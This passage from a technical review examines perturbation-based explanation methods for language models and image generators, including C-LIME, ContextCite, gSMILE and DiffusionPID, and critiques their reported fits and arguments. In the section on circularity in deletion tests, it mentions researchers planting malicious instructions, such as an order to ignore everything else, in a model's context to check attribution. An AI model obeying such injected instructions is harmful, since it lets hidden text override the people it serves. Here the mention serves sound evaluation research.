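- BARTScore uses a second language model and measures the mean log probability that it would produce y° when given y as its input.
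- The entailment score uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and takes the log-odds that y° implies y, optionally combined with the reverse.

These scores can detect a paraphrase, which log probability may penalise. However, each relies on an extra model, so the explanation reflects that model's errors as well as the behaviour of the model being explained. If the model being explained samples its words, its output can also differ between runs by chance.

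### MExGen's regression for long documents

A news article may contain hundreds of words, and running a large model on 5,000 altered copies takes a lot of computation. MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, uses fewer queries by scoring whole sentences first. It then splits only the most important sentences into phrases or words and computes the scores again. In the summarization experiments, it split at most three sentences into phrases of up to ten tokens, and in question answering it split the top-scoring sentence into words.

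Its version of LIME, C-LIME, uses ten perturbations per unit, so an input with 20 units needs 200. It usually removes no more than three units at once, which for 20 units allows 1,351 of about a million possible combinations. C-LIME gives the same total weight to each number of removed units, so with a limit of three, the unaltered prompt alone carries a quarter of the weight. Its coefficients therefore describe the effects of small cuts to a nearly complete document. The experiments fitted the linear model without a penalty so that every unit received a score.

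The researchers compared C-LIME with three alternatives. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values using only the units within two places of the one it is scoring. Leave-one-out removes each unit once and records how much the target falls. Partition SHAP, which comes with the SHAP library, groups neighbouring tokens into clusters. The tests used the first 100 articles from each of two news summarization datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and 200 questions from SQuAD, where each answer comes from a supplied paragraph.

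The table gives the area under the deletion curve until 20% of the tokens are deleted; larger is better. DistilBart has 306 million parameters, Flan-T5-Large has 770 million and Flan-UL2 has 20 billion. The researchers used log probability as the target for the two smaller models. They could access Flan-UL2 only through an interface that returns text, so they used a score very similar to BARTScore instead.

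| Dataset and model | C-LIME | Partition SHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 14.7 | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 13.5 | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 |

C-LIME beat Partition SHAP in every row, but the regression may not explain most of its lead. On XSUM with DistilBart, C-LIME led Partition SHAP by 4.0 points, and leave-one-out, which uses no regression, led it by 3.4. Leave-one-out uses the same units as MExGen, which suggests that sensible units mattered more there than the fitting method. With Flan-UL2, however, leave-one-out fell behind Partition SHAP, so removing several units together did add information.

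### How much the scalarizer matters

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested whether the scalarizer changes the explanation by computing rank correlations between the scores that different scalarizers produced for the same inputs. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between BERTScore and the summarization score used for Flan-UL2 was 0.75 for DistilBart on XSUM and 0.83 for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD. Log probability gave clearly different rankings from all the text-only scores, though BERTScore came closest to it on XSUM.

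When the researchers scored each explanation with several different targets, log probability did well on all of them, and they recommend it wherever it is available. But most of the 88 machine-learning practitioners they surveyed at a large technology company preferred explanations based on BERTScore. The participants saw explanations of DistilBart's summaries and were asked which better explained how the model had produced the text. With C-LIME, 54.5% chose BERTScore, 35.2% chose log probability and the rest found the two identical. With L-SHAP, 60.2% chose BERTScore and 34.1% chose log probability.

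Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that having only text to work with may sometimes involve no loss. The survey supports this only weakly, because participants could not see inside DistilBart and were judging plausibility, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The survey also showed no significant difference between C-LIME and Partition SHAP, although the two differed widely in the deletion test on the same model and dataset. BERTScore may simply highlight words whose connection with the summary is easier to see.

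### ContextCite and sparse explanations

A user who wants to check one claim in a long answer can make that claim the target. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models that answer from supplied documents. It removes parts of the documents, usually sentences, and its target is the probability of the selected statement given the question, the remaining text and the answer up to that point.

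ContextCite distinguishes between a source that supports a statement and one that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence and reports the opposite, the sentence caused the report but does not support it. The method looks for causes, so it should give the misread sentence a high score.

The surrogate predicts the logit of the probability p, log[p/(1 − p)]. A straight line can go outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability, but a logit can be any number. The logit is 0 when p = 0.5 and about 2.2 when p = 0.9. For a long statement, p is usually tiny, so the logit is almost the same as the log probability. At p = 0.001, both are about −6.91.

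In one example, ContextCite used 32 masks for a context of 98 sentences. With fewer masks than coefficients, least squares has no unique solution, so ContextCite uses Lasso, whose penalty sets most of the coefficients to zero. The solution then depends on the assumption that few sentences matter.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by counting a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the statement by at least a factor of two. They found few relevant sentences per statement, even in long contexts, for both summaries and answers to questions. In the 98-sentence example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each. These results give the penalty more support than a default setting would have, but 32 masks would still work poorly for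 a statement that draws a little on each of 40 sentences.

ContextCite samples every mask with equal probability, so on average it removes half of the sentences. This helps when the context repeats a fact. Suppose the target is 1 if either of two sentences with the same fact remains, and 0 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0, because the other one always remains. With ContextCite's masks, the average target is 1 when the first sentence is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so an unpenalized regression gives each sentence a coefficient of 0.5. C-LIME would rarely remove both from a long document, so its scores would be much closer to 0. The drawback of ContextCite's masks is that the scores describe the model's behavior on a heavily cut context.

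With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, semantic similarity, gradients and attention weights. The tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Attention weights came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini. Using more masks, up to 256, could improve the scores further.

### Scoring sentences without querying the model each time

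In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) replace the separate regression for each output with a network trained once for each language model. They first collect prompts and responses from the model and train an energy function, which assigns a low number to sentences that belong together and a high number to mismatched ones. They then train a second network to select prompt sentences that have low energy with a chosen output sentence and leave out those that have high energy. A penalty keeps the selection small. After training, the network can explain an output without querying the language model.

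The comparison includes two sentence-level versions of LIME. One uses the log probability of the chosen output sentence as its target, and the other uses only text and measures how much the newly generated output deteriorates. In the WikiBio test, a language model wrote short biographies from lists of facts, and a simple string-matching program linked each sentence to the facts whose wording it resembled. The agreement score is the share of cases in which one method's top sentence ranked first or second under the other.

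| Method | Agreement with string matching |
|---|---|
| LIME, text-only target | 0.944 |
| Energy-based network | 0.712 |
| LIME, log-probability target | 0.168 |

The log-probability version of LIME agreed much better (0.761) with a method that removes one sentence at a time and measures the same log probability. This suggests that changing the target changed the explanation far more than changing the fitting method did. The exact figures may be unreliable, because in the reverse comparison the top choice of string matching agreed perfectly with all six methods that used the model's probabilities or internal workings, even though several of those methods seldom agreed with each other. Ties in the scores or a fault in the comparison may explain this.

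None of these figures shows which facts the language model used. A biography may closely repeat a fact's wording, but the model might have produced the same sentence from other facts in the list. For this reason, Rezaee and colleagues treat agreement as a measure of plausibility and test faithfulness separately.

They also call the interpretation of generative models fundamentally ill-posed, because the outputs are large and complex. In Hadamard's sense, this is too strong for text, since once the user chooses the original output's log probability as the target, each mask has a number and the regression has a solution. It is still hard to decide whether that target was the right one and to find an independent answer to check the explanation against.

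### Distances as targets

Another approach is to measure how much the output changes. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) regresses the distance between the original and perturbed outputs on the words of the prompt. Dehghani's dissertation applies the same procedure to image editors.

gSMILE measures distance with the Word Mover's Distance, which places words in a vector space and finds the least total movement needed to turn the words of one text into those of another. It does this twice for each perturbation. The distance δ between the original and perturbed prompts sets the weight, exp(−(δ/σ)²), where σ is the kernel width. The distance between the two outputs is the target. The program then fits a weighted linear regression and colours each word according to its coefficient.

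A distance cannot be negative and is zero when the two outputs are identical, so it shows that an output changed but not in which direction. Suppose that in the prompt "Explain photosynthesis briefly with examples", the word "briefly" shortens the answer by 50 words and "with examples" lengthens it by 50. The table compares the length of the answer with its distance from the original length.

| Units kept | Length in words | Distance from original |
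|---|---|---|
| briefly, with examples | 100 | 0 |
| briefly | 50 | 50 |
| with examples | 150 | 50 |
| neither | 100 | 0 |

With length as the target and equal weights, the regression fits perfectly and gives "briefly" a coefficient of −50 and "with examples" a coefficient of +50. With distance as the target, both coefficients and R squared are 0, because removing both units brings the answer back to 100 words. Using distance turns an additive effect into an interaction. If the last row, where both units are removed, had almost no weight, both coefficients would be about −50. That would show that both units matter, but not that one shortens the answer and the other lengthens it. Changes of meaning can also cancel, and similarity scores such as BERTScore have the same limitation.

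Unlike a distance, log probability can rise as well as fall when a unit is removed. In another of the Captum examples, Miglani and colleagues gave a model four sample film reviews with their labels before asking it to classify a favourable review. All four samples had negative scores for the correct answer, "Positive", which means they made it less likely. A distance would have shown only that the samples affected the output. The same limit applies to Dehghani and colleagues' comparison of prompts about the meaning of life from men's and women's perspectives. They found that "women" had a larger weight than "men" for GPT-3.5, but the weights do not indicate how the answers differed.

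gSMILE also filters its data. It estimates whether each output distance could have arisen by chance and excludes perturbations whose distance is not significant. But a small distance is evidence that the removed words did not matter. Leaving such cases out can distort the coefficients, since it selects observations by the very quantity that the regression has to predict.

### The Lipschitz and Taylor argument

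Dehghani and colleagues give a theoretical argument for using a linear surrogate. They assume that the language model is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant L times the change in its input. The output distance is then Lipschitz too. They conclude that this distance is differentiable, and that a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a straight line near one point, justifies the linear fit.

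The conclusion does not follow, since |t| is Lipschitz with L = 1 but has no derivative at t = 0. Rademacher's theorem guarantees that a Lipschitz function of finitely many real variables is differentiable almost everywhere, but the exceptions can include the point that matters here, the original prompt, where the distance reaches its minimum of zero.

Write D(x) for the distance between the original output and the output for an input x, and x₀ for the original prompt. If D had a non-zero gradient at x₀, a small step against the gradient would make the distance negative, which is impossible. So there are only two possibilities:

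- D has a kink at x₀, like |t| at 0, and there is no gradient to use.
- D is smooth at x₀, like t² at 0, and the gradient is zero. The Taylor approximation is then D(x) ≈ 0, which would make every word equally unimportant.

The regression can still work even though this argument fails. Deleting a word is a jump from one prompt to another, so Taylor's theorem, which concerns small changes, has little bearing on it. Masks also only remove words, so only the side t ≥ 0 matters, and |t| is linear there. If each deleted word adds a fixed amount to the distance, a regression on masks will recover those amounts exactly, despite the kink at t = 0.

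Experiments are needed to show whether real outputs behave like that. Calling the distance Lipschitz does not settle the question, because any function on a finite set of distinct prompts is Lipschitz if L is large enough. Dehghani and colleagues list as a limitation of gSMILE that small changes to tokens can cause disproportionately large changes in the output, even when the prompt's meaning is largely intact. They acknowledge that this challenges the assumption of local smoothness.

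### How well gSMILE fits text

The experiments used three models that were already old when the paper appeared in October 2025. The first column of figures gives each model's published benchmark accuracy. The second gives the probability that gSMILE ranked a keyword the researchers had marked above an unmarked word. The third gives the average Jaccard index between the important words before and after the researchers added an irrelevant token to the end of a prompt. The last two give the weighted R squared for "What is the meaning of life?" with 32 and 256 perturbations.

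| Model | Benchmark accuracy | Keyword ranking | Jaccard index | R², 32 | R², 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 70.0% | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.8% | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

Dehghani and colleagues read the fall in R squared as a trade-off and suggest 64 to 128 perturbations as a compromise. A simpler reading is that the larger samples give a more reliable estimate of a poor fit. The prompt has six words, and a regression with six units and 32 observations would reach an average R squared of about 0.19 on pure noise. Overfitting explains only part of the fall, because the adjusted R squared, which corrects for the number of units, also fell from about 0.64 to 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and to 0.22 for Llama. A sum of separate word effects therefore leaves more than half of the variation unexplained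 for all three models. The unexplained variation may come from interactions between words, random variation in the outputs, or both.

R squared also guided the choice of the Word Mover's Distance, which gave 0.71 on GPT-3.5 when applied to both prompts and outputs, while cosine distance gave 0.32. But the two distances give the linear model different targets to fit. The model may fit one distance better because that distance varies more simply, whether or not it captures the changes a user cares about.

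Dehghani and colleagues define faithfulness in an unusual way, as the correlation between the models' published accuracy and their keyword-ranking scores, and obtain r = 0.994. They compare only three models, two of which have the same ranking score, so the correlation mostly reflects Claude 2.1 coming first on both measures. With three models, even a correlation this high has a p-value of about 0.07. The correlations for two other keyword scores were about 0.80, with p-values of about 0.4.

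More data would not fix the definition. A model can do well on a benchmark while an explanation of its output is wrong, and a faithful explanation of a weak model might show that the model relies on irrelevant words. If an explanation ranks the researchers' keywords highly, that shows it is plausible.

### Circularity in deletion tests

The deletion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it checks an explanation against the model's behaviour. But it repeats the procedure that produced LIME's coefficients, often with the same target, so a high score could mean only that the method and the test share a definition of importance. For example, when the test removes a single unit, no other method can beat leave-one-out, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note, because leave-one-out ranks units by the effect of removing each one.

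Cohen-Wang and colleagues support this definition by arguing that if a part of the context led to a statement, removing it should substantially affect that statement. On this view, the scores are predictions about the effect of removing text, so testing them by removing text is not circular. This argument covers claims about what happens when text is missing, but not claims about what would happen if the text said something different.

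A surrogate needs testing on masks that were not used to fit it. ContextCite's second test draws random masks, adds up the scores of the sentences that each mask keeps, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the statement. The paper reports high correlations across datasets and models. It also measures the surrogate's errors on masks left out of the fit. This rules out mere memorisation of the fitted masks, although the new masks damage the text in the same way.

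The test can also use a different target from the one used in the fit. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues fitted C-LIME to BERTScore but tested it with log probability, it could still beat Partition SHAP, which used log probability as its target. That advantage cannot come from sharing a target with the test. However, explanations generally did best when the two targets matched, so part of an ordinary deletion score reflects the match. The faithfulness test of Rezaee and colleagues also removes text, but goes a little further by having the model write new text, once from the selected sentences alone and once from all the others. If the selection is good, the first output should preserve the content of the original sentence and the second should lose it.

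Stronger evidence comes from cases with a known cause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the context, such as an order to ignore everything else, and examined the attacks that controlled the answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This result avoids the circularity because the cause was known without a deletion test. However, these attacks are close to the easiest case for a sparse linear surrogate, because one sentence overrides all the others.

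## Image generators: choosing what to measure in the picture

LIME can remove words from an image generator's prompt just as it does with a language model, but choosing what to measure in the output is harder. Many language models provide the probability of their original answer, whereas an image generator normally returns only pixels. The user has to decide which property of the picture to measure: whether it contains a particular object, how closely it matches a style, how much one region has changed, or how far the whole picture's embedding (the list of numbers a neural network produces to summarise an image) is from that of the original.

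### One prompt, two rankings

Suppose someone generates a picture from the prompt "a fox in the snow" and treats "fox" and "snow" as the units. One reasonable target is the probability an object detector assigns to a fox being present. Another is the share of the picture that is white. The table shows invented results for the four masks.

| Units kept | Probability of a fox | White share of the picture |
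|---|---|---|
| fox, snow | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| fox | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| snow | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| neither | 0.02 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, regressing the detector's probability gives "fox" a coefficient of 0.92 and "snow" 0.02. Regressing the white share gives "snow" 0.60 and "fox" −0.10. The "fox" coefficient is negative because the animal covers some of the snow. Both regressions fit perfectly and have unique solutions, so the coefficients differ because the two scores measure different properties of the picture, not because either problem is ill-posed.

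Measuring the distance between whole pictures still involves a choice about what to measure, because the result depends on how the distance weighs different changes. If the distance adds up the changes in the two columns, removing only "fox" changes the picture by 0.92 + 0.10 = 1.02 and removing only "snow" changes it by 0.02 + 0.60 = 0.62, so "fox" ranks first. If the distance counts the white share three times as heavily, the totals are 1.22 and 1.82, and "snow" ranks first. An embedding has similar weights spread over hundreds of numbers, and its user rarely knows what they are.

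More specific targets have other drawbacks. A detector or a style classifier adds its own errors to the explanation. A score for one region makes sense only if the region shows the same thing in every picture. If removing "snow" moves the fox to the left, the area where it stood now shows background, and the score changes a lot even if the fox looks the same. This matters less for programs that edit an existing photograph, since they usually keep its layout.

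### gSMILE with image editors

An instruction-based image editor alters a picture according to a written instruction, such as "make it rainy". *Mapping the Mind of an Instruction-based Image Editing using SMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) applied gSMILE to three such editors: Instruct-Pix2Pix, a general-purpose editor; Img2Img-Turbo, which alters a picture in a single diffusion step; and Diffusers-Inpaint, which specialises in repainting parts of a picture.

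The program gives the editor the same picture each time but deletes different combinations of words from the instruction. The edit produced by the full instruction is the reference. DINOv2, a network that learned to summarise images without human labels, converts each edited picture into an embedding. Dehghani and colleagues chose it because comparing pixels directly would mostly capture colour and surface structure. The regression target is the Wasserstein distance between each embedding and the reference's, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of values into the other. The weighting, the regression and the colouring of words work as in the text version.

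Their formula for the distance leaves some doubt about the target. It compares two embeddings a and b position by position:

W = [ (1/n) Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − bⱼ‖ᵖ ]^(1/p)

For lists of single numbers, this is a Wasserstein distance only if the program sorts both lists first. For example, the distance between (0, 1) and (1, 0) is 1 when they are compared position by position, but 0 after sorting because they contain the same values. The paper's significance test for distances treats its inputs as two sets of values, which suggests that the program sorts them. If the program also sorted the coordinates of whole embeddings, the target would not depend on which coordinates had changed.

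Most of the experiments used the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing". In examples from Dehghani's dissertation, Instruct-Pix2Pix still produced a snowy scene when this was shortened to "To make snowing", but not when it was shortened to "weather to" or "Transform the to it". When the researchers applied the full instruction to ten pictures, with 30 perturbations each, "snowing" had the greatest influence on the edits. This agrees with what is visible in the pictures, which is some evidence of faithfulness.

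The researchers also plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which arranges data on a flat map so that close neighbours stay together. Edits with different weather keywords formed separate clusters, and the researchers concluded that a linear surrogate could capture the editor's behaviour. But separate clusters show only that the keyword makes a difference. If the distance depends on "snowing" alone, a linear model will fit it perfectly whatever the editor does internally, because any function of a single zero-or-one variable is linear. An instruction with several words that matter, such as "add a red umbrella and remove the car", would therefore be a harder test than one with a single dominant word.

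### How well the surrogate fits

With 64 perturbations of the snow instruction, the weighted R squared was 0.72 for Instruct-Pix2Pix, 0.62 for Img2Img-Turbo and 0.13 for Diffusers-Inpaint. After adjustment for the number of words, the values were 0.69, 0.58 and 0.02. Dehghani and colleagues attribute the low fit for Diffusers-Inpaint to the editor's poor performance and did not calculate its fit under other conditions. The table gives their results for the other two editors, along with the weighted mean squared error of the surrogate.

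| Perturbations | Instruct-Pix2Pix: R² | Adjusted R² | Error | Img2Img-Turbo: R² | Adjusted R² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.018 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.042 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.012 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.019 |
| 128 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.022 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.032 |
| 256 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.025 |

For Instruct-Pix2Pix, R² falls steadily as the number of perturbations grows. Overfitting explains little of this, because adjusted R² falls almost as far. But the surrogate's error was smallest with 256 perturbations, less than half of what it was with 32. Dividing the error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the distances the surrogate predicts, which was about 0.080 with 32 perturbations and 0.016 with 256. So R² fell because the distances varied much less, not because the surrogate became worse at predicting them.

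A fivefold drop in variance is hard to explain by sampling alone, unless a few heavily weighted perturbations dominated the smaller run. The runs may have differed in another way, such as the input picture or the scale of the distances. Img2Img-Turbo shows no steady trend, so the table is weak evidence about how many perturbations an explanation needs.

The instruction has seven words, so it has only 2⁷ = 128 possible masks. If only the masks vary, a run of 256 perturbations must repeat some of them, and if every mask is equally likely, it will include about 111 different ones. If the random noise is the same for every edit, identical masks produce identical pictures. The run is then close to a complete survey of the masks, and 0.51 is close to the best that any sum of word effects could achieve with that target and those weights. If the noise varies, some of the unexplained half is random,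 and comparing the distances from identical masks would show how much. It is unclear from the description of the method whether every edit used the same seed.

By the same calculation, the variance of the distances for Diffusers-Inpaint was about 0.036, not far below the 0.043 for Instruct-Pix2Pix in the run with 64 perturbations. Unless the program rescaled the distances, the edited pictures differed from one another, but the presence or absence of individual words accounted for almost none of the difference. Random noise or interactions between words could produce this result.

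Dehghani defines fit over the same perturbations used to fit the regression and describes no test on unseen masks. Such a test would take little compute for a seven-word instruction, because the program could fit the surrogate to 64 of the masks and predict the distances for the other 64.

Another experiment used Instruct-Pix2Pix with 30 perturbations and changed only the distance measures. The distance between instructions sets the weights, and the distance between pictures is the target.

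| Distance between instructions | Distance between pictures | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.76 |
| Cosine | Wasserstein | 0.86 |
| Wasserstein | Cosine | 0.86 |
| Wasserstein | Wasserstein | 0.95 |

As with the Word Mover's Distance for text, the higher R squared does not show that the Wasserstein distance gives the best explanation, because changing the distance between pictures changes the target. A target that recorded only whether the picture contained snow could reach an R squared of 1 and would miss every other change. The highest value in the table is also hard to reconcile with the earlier run of 32 perturbations, where the same editor reached only 0.78, also with Wasserstein distances. The gap between these two similar runs is nearly as large as the whole range in the table. It might be due to a different instruction, a different picture or chance.

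### Keywords, stability and repeated runs

Dehghani and colleagues also tested whether the explanations highlighted the right words and whether they stayed stable, both after a trivial change to the instruction and over repeated runs. The table reports the same keyword-ranking score and Jaccard index as the text experiments, along with the standard deviation of the coefficients.

| Editor | Keyword ranking, ten instructions | Keyword ranking, ten pictures | Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
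|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-Pix2Pix | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.127 |
| Img2Img-Turbo | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.008 |
| Diffusers-Inpaint | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.006 |

As with text, the researchers chose the keywords themselves, so the ranking scores measure plausibility. They treat the low scores of Diffusers-Inpaint as a weakness of the editor, but if the editor does not respond to "snowing", a low rank for the word is correct. They also report the share of words that gSMILE correctly classified as keywords or non-keywords. On the ten pictures, this was 0.957 for Instruct-Pix2Pix, 0.829 for Img2Img-Turbo and 0.771 for Diffusers-Inpaint. If "snowing" was the only keyword among the seven words, marking no words as keywords would score 0.857, higher than the results for Img2Img-Turbo and Diffusers-Inpaint.

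For the stability test, the researchers added "###" to the end of ten instructions. All three editors scored 0.85, including the one whose surrogate explained almost nothing, so the test seems unable to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. This may be because of how it builds the sets it compares. If each set contains every word that received a coefficient, a six-word instruction and the same instruction with "###" share six of seven items, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.857 regardless of the coefficients. Even without this problem, adding a meaningless symbol is a much milder change than replacing words with synonyms.

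Wording does affect these editors. In another experiment on ten pictures, the researchers asked for the same change in different grammatical forms. Nouns and adjectives such as "snowy" gave more consistent results than "-ing" forms or instructions with "make" and "must".

The consistency test repeated the procedure 1,000 times with 30 perturbations. For Diffusers-Inpaint, the paper reports a variance of 0.0776 and a standard deviation of 0.0060, which can't both be right because the square root of 0.0776 is 0.279. The editor's explanations are the most consistent of the three if the standard deviation is correct, but the least consistent if the variance is.

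The figure for Img2Img-Turbo is suspiciously small, at about a ninth of what the sampling formula for text gives. With balanced masks and the surrogate's error from the run of 32 perturbations, that formula gives a standard deviation of about 2 × √(0.042/30) = 0.075 when the program redraws the masks. The program may have reused one set of masks, in which case the test measured only whether the editor and the regression return the same result twice. The coefficients may also be on a different scale from the distances.

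### The case for treating the editor as a black box

Dehghani argues that gSMILE suits commercial systems because it needs no access to the model's internals. The snow experiment partly supports this claim, since it recovered a real connection between a word and a visual change from inputs and outputs alone. But the reported image experiments cover only three editors, none of them a closed commercial service. Dehghani also acknowledges that linear surrogates may be inadequate for highly non-linear systems such as diffusion models.

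Running time limits how many perturbations are practical. With 60 perturbations of the instruction, explaining an Instruct-Pix2Pix edit took 1,013 seconds with ordinary LIME and 1,208 seconds with gSMILE, which takes longer to calculate distances. At LIME's rate of about 17 seconds per perturbation, the 5,000 perturbations that are standard for text would take almost a day. This makes small samples tempting, and they are enough to cover every mask for short instructions, but 60 perturbations of a 30-word prompt would leave only about two observations for each coefficient.

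### Measuring information inside the model

Diffusion models have a counterpart to the log probability of the original output, a common target for text. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. If its prediction for a pixel changes a lot when it receives a word, the word carries a lot of information about that pixel. *DiffusionPID* (Zawar, Dewan and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure what words contribute separately and together. It keeps the picture fixed and compares the model's predictions with and without the words, so it needs no detector or embedding distance.

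The information that a text y gives about an image or pixel x is the amount by which y raises the log probability of x:

i(y; x) = log p(x | y) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ E‖ε̂(x_α) − ε̂(x_α | y)‖² dα

Here x_α is a copy of x with noise at level α, ε̂ is the noise the model predicts, and E is an average over random noise. The integral covers all noise levels, and Zawar and colleagues estimate it from 50 samples. The formula assumes the model predicts noise as well as possible. Its last expression is never negative, although a word can make a particular image less probable. The two sides therefore agree on average over images but not necessarily for each image.

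Partial information decomposition splits the information from two words, y₁ and y₂, into four parts:

i(y₁, y₂; x) = r + u₁ + u₂ + s

The redundancy r is what both words convey, u₁ and u₂ are unique to one word each, and the synergy s appears only when the words occur together. Once r is known, the rest follows by subtraction: u₁ = i(y₁; x) − r, u₂ = i(y₂; x) − r, and s is what remains. For the redundancy, Zawar and colleagues use

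r = min[−log p(y₁), −log p(y₂)] − min[−log p(y₁ | x), −log p(y₂ | x)]

The probabilities p(y₁) and p(y₂) come from BERT, used here for its original task of filling in missing words. The probabilities p(y₁ | x) and p(y₂ | x) follow from these and the image model's information scores i(y; x), since −log p(y | x) = −log p(y) − i(y; x).

This makes the result depend on a second model that is unrelated to pictures. Suppose y₁ alone gives 2 units of information about an image, y₂ alone gives 1.5, and both together give 4. Suppose also −log p(y₁) is 5. The table shows the decomposition for two possible values of −log p(y₂).

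| | −log p(y₂) = 4 | −log p(y₂) = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Unique to y₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unique to y₂ | 0 | −0.5 |
| Synergy | 2 | 2.5 |

The image model behaves the same way in both columns, but every entry changes when BERT assigns y₂ a lower probability. If one word is more probable than the other both before and after the image is considered, the formula always gives it zero unique information. A negative value is also hard to interpret as a contribution. Small differences between these scores therefore need caution, especially when the words differ greatly in frequency.

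### What DiffusionPID found

Zawar and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model. Their clearest examples involve words with two meanings. In a prompt about someone swinging a baseball bat, "bat" had higher synergy with "baseball" than with "he" or "swung", and the picture showed the sports equipment, not the animal. In another prompt, "coworker" should have indicated that "mole" meant a spy, but the model drew the animal, and the synergy between the two words was low. A linear surrogate would have to divide such a joint effect between the words.

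The model also sometimes failed when a prompt asked for two similar things, drawing only one or merging them. It fused "cat" and "elephant" into one animal and produced a single object for "pizza" and "sandwich". Redundancy was high in the affected parts of both pictures. Zawar and colleagues conclude that the model confuses the meanings of the two words. The maps are consistent with this, but they show where the words carry overlapping information, not why the model treats them alike.

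The researchers checked some of these results by removing words from the prompt. In a picture with high redundancy around a computer mouse, deleting "mouse" changed little, while deleting "laptop" changed the picture drastically. Simpler information scores for single words were high for "mouse" and would have suggested a large effect. This test goes beyond the scores because the model has to generate a new picture. The paper's main text gives individual examples of the test but no overall success rate.

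In the larger study, on social bias, the researchers combined 188 occupations with "male" and "female" and measured the redundancy between occupation and gender on a scale from 0 to 1. For "doctor", it was 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female"; for "plumber", 0.605 and 0.038; for "babysitter", 0.240 and 0.531. The averages over all occupations were 0.286 for "male" and 0.194 for "female". A similar test with four ethnic groups gave averages of 0.133 for "Black", 0.233 for "Asian", 0.236 for "Hispanic" and 0.255 for "Caucasian".

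Zawar and colleagues infer that the model is less likely to generate women or Black people in any occupation. The large differences for individual occupations fit familiar stereotypes, so the method plausibly detects real associations. The averages are weaker evidence of how often the model generates each group, because every prompt in the experiment named a gender or ethnicity. Measuring that frequency would require prompts that leave it unspecified. The formula also uses BERT's probabilities for "male", "female" and the four ethnic terms, which could account for part of the gaps.

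DiffusionPID analyzes two words or phrases at a time, so covering every pair of words in a seven-word prompt takes 21 analyses. An extended version takes the rest of the prompt into account but still decomposes the contributions of only two words or phrases. Both versions need the model's noise predictions, which closed commercial services do not normally provide. Users of those services can still remove words and compare the resulting pictures, but they have to choose what to measure in them.

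## Image generators: random noise and abrupt changes of outcome

Even with a fixed way to score pictures, LIME has no definite target, because the same prompt can produce pictures with different scores depending on the seed. A tiny change can also switch a picture from one subject to another. Averaging over many pictures reduces the random variation but also hides these switches.

### From noise to picture

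A diffusion model learns from pictures mixed with noise:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x₀ is a clean picture, ε is random noise, and α_t falls from 1 to 0 as the time t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). A network learns to predict ε from the noisy picture x_t, the time t and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. In each step the network predicts the noise, ε̂. The program subtracts this to estimate the clean picture, then mixes the estimate with slightly less of the same noise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, give the equations for DDIM, a widely used sampler (a procedure for carrying out these steps):

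x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

x_next = √α_next · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_next) · ε̂

Suppose one pixel has the value 1.0 when α_t is 0.36, and the network predicts noise of 0.5. The estimate of the clean pixel is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1.0. If α_next is 0.64, the pixel's next value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the network makes a new prediction from there.

The prompt acts through ε̂. Most text-to-image models use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes:

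ε̂ = ε̂(no prompt) + η · [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)]

If the network predicts 0.30 without a prompt and 0.35 with one, a guidance strength of η = 4 gives a guided prediction of 0.50. If deleting a word lowers the 0.35 to 0.33, the guided prediction falls to 0.42. Guidance multiplies the effect of the deletion by four at every step.

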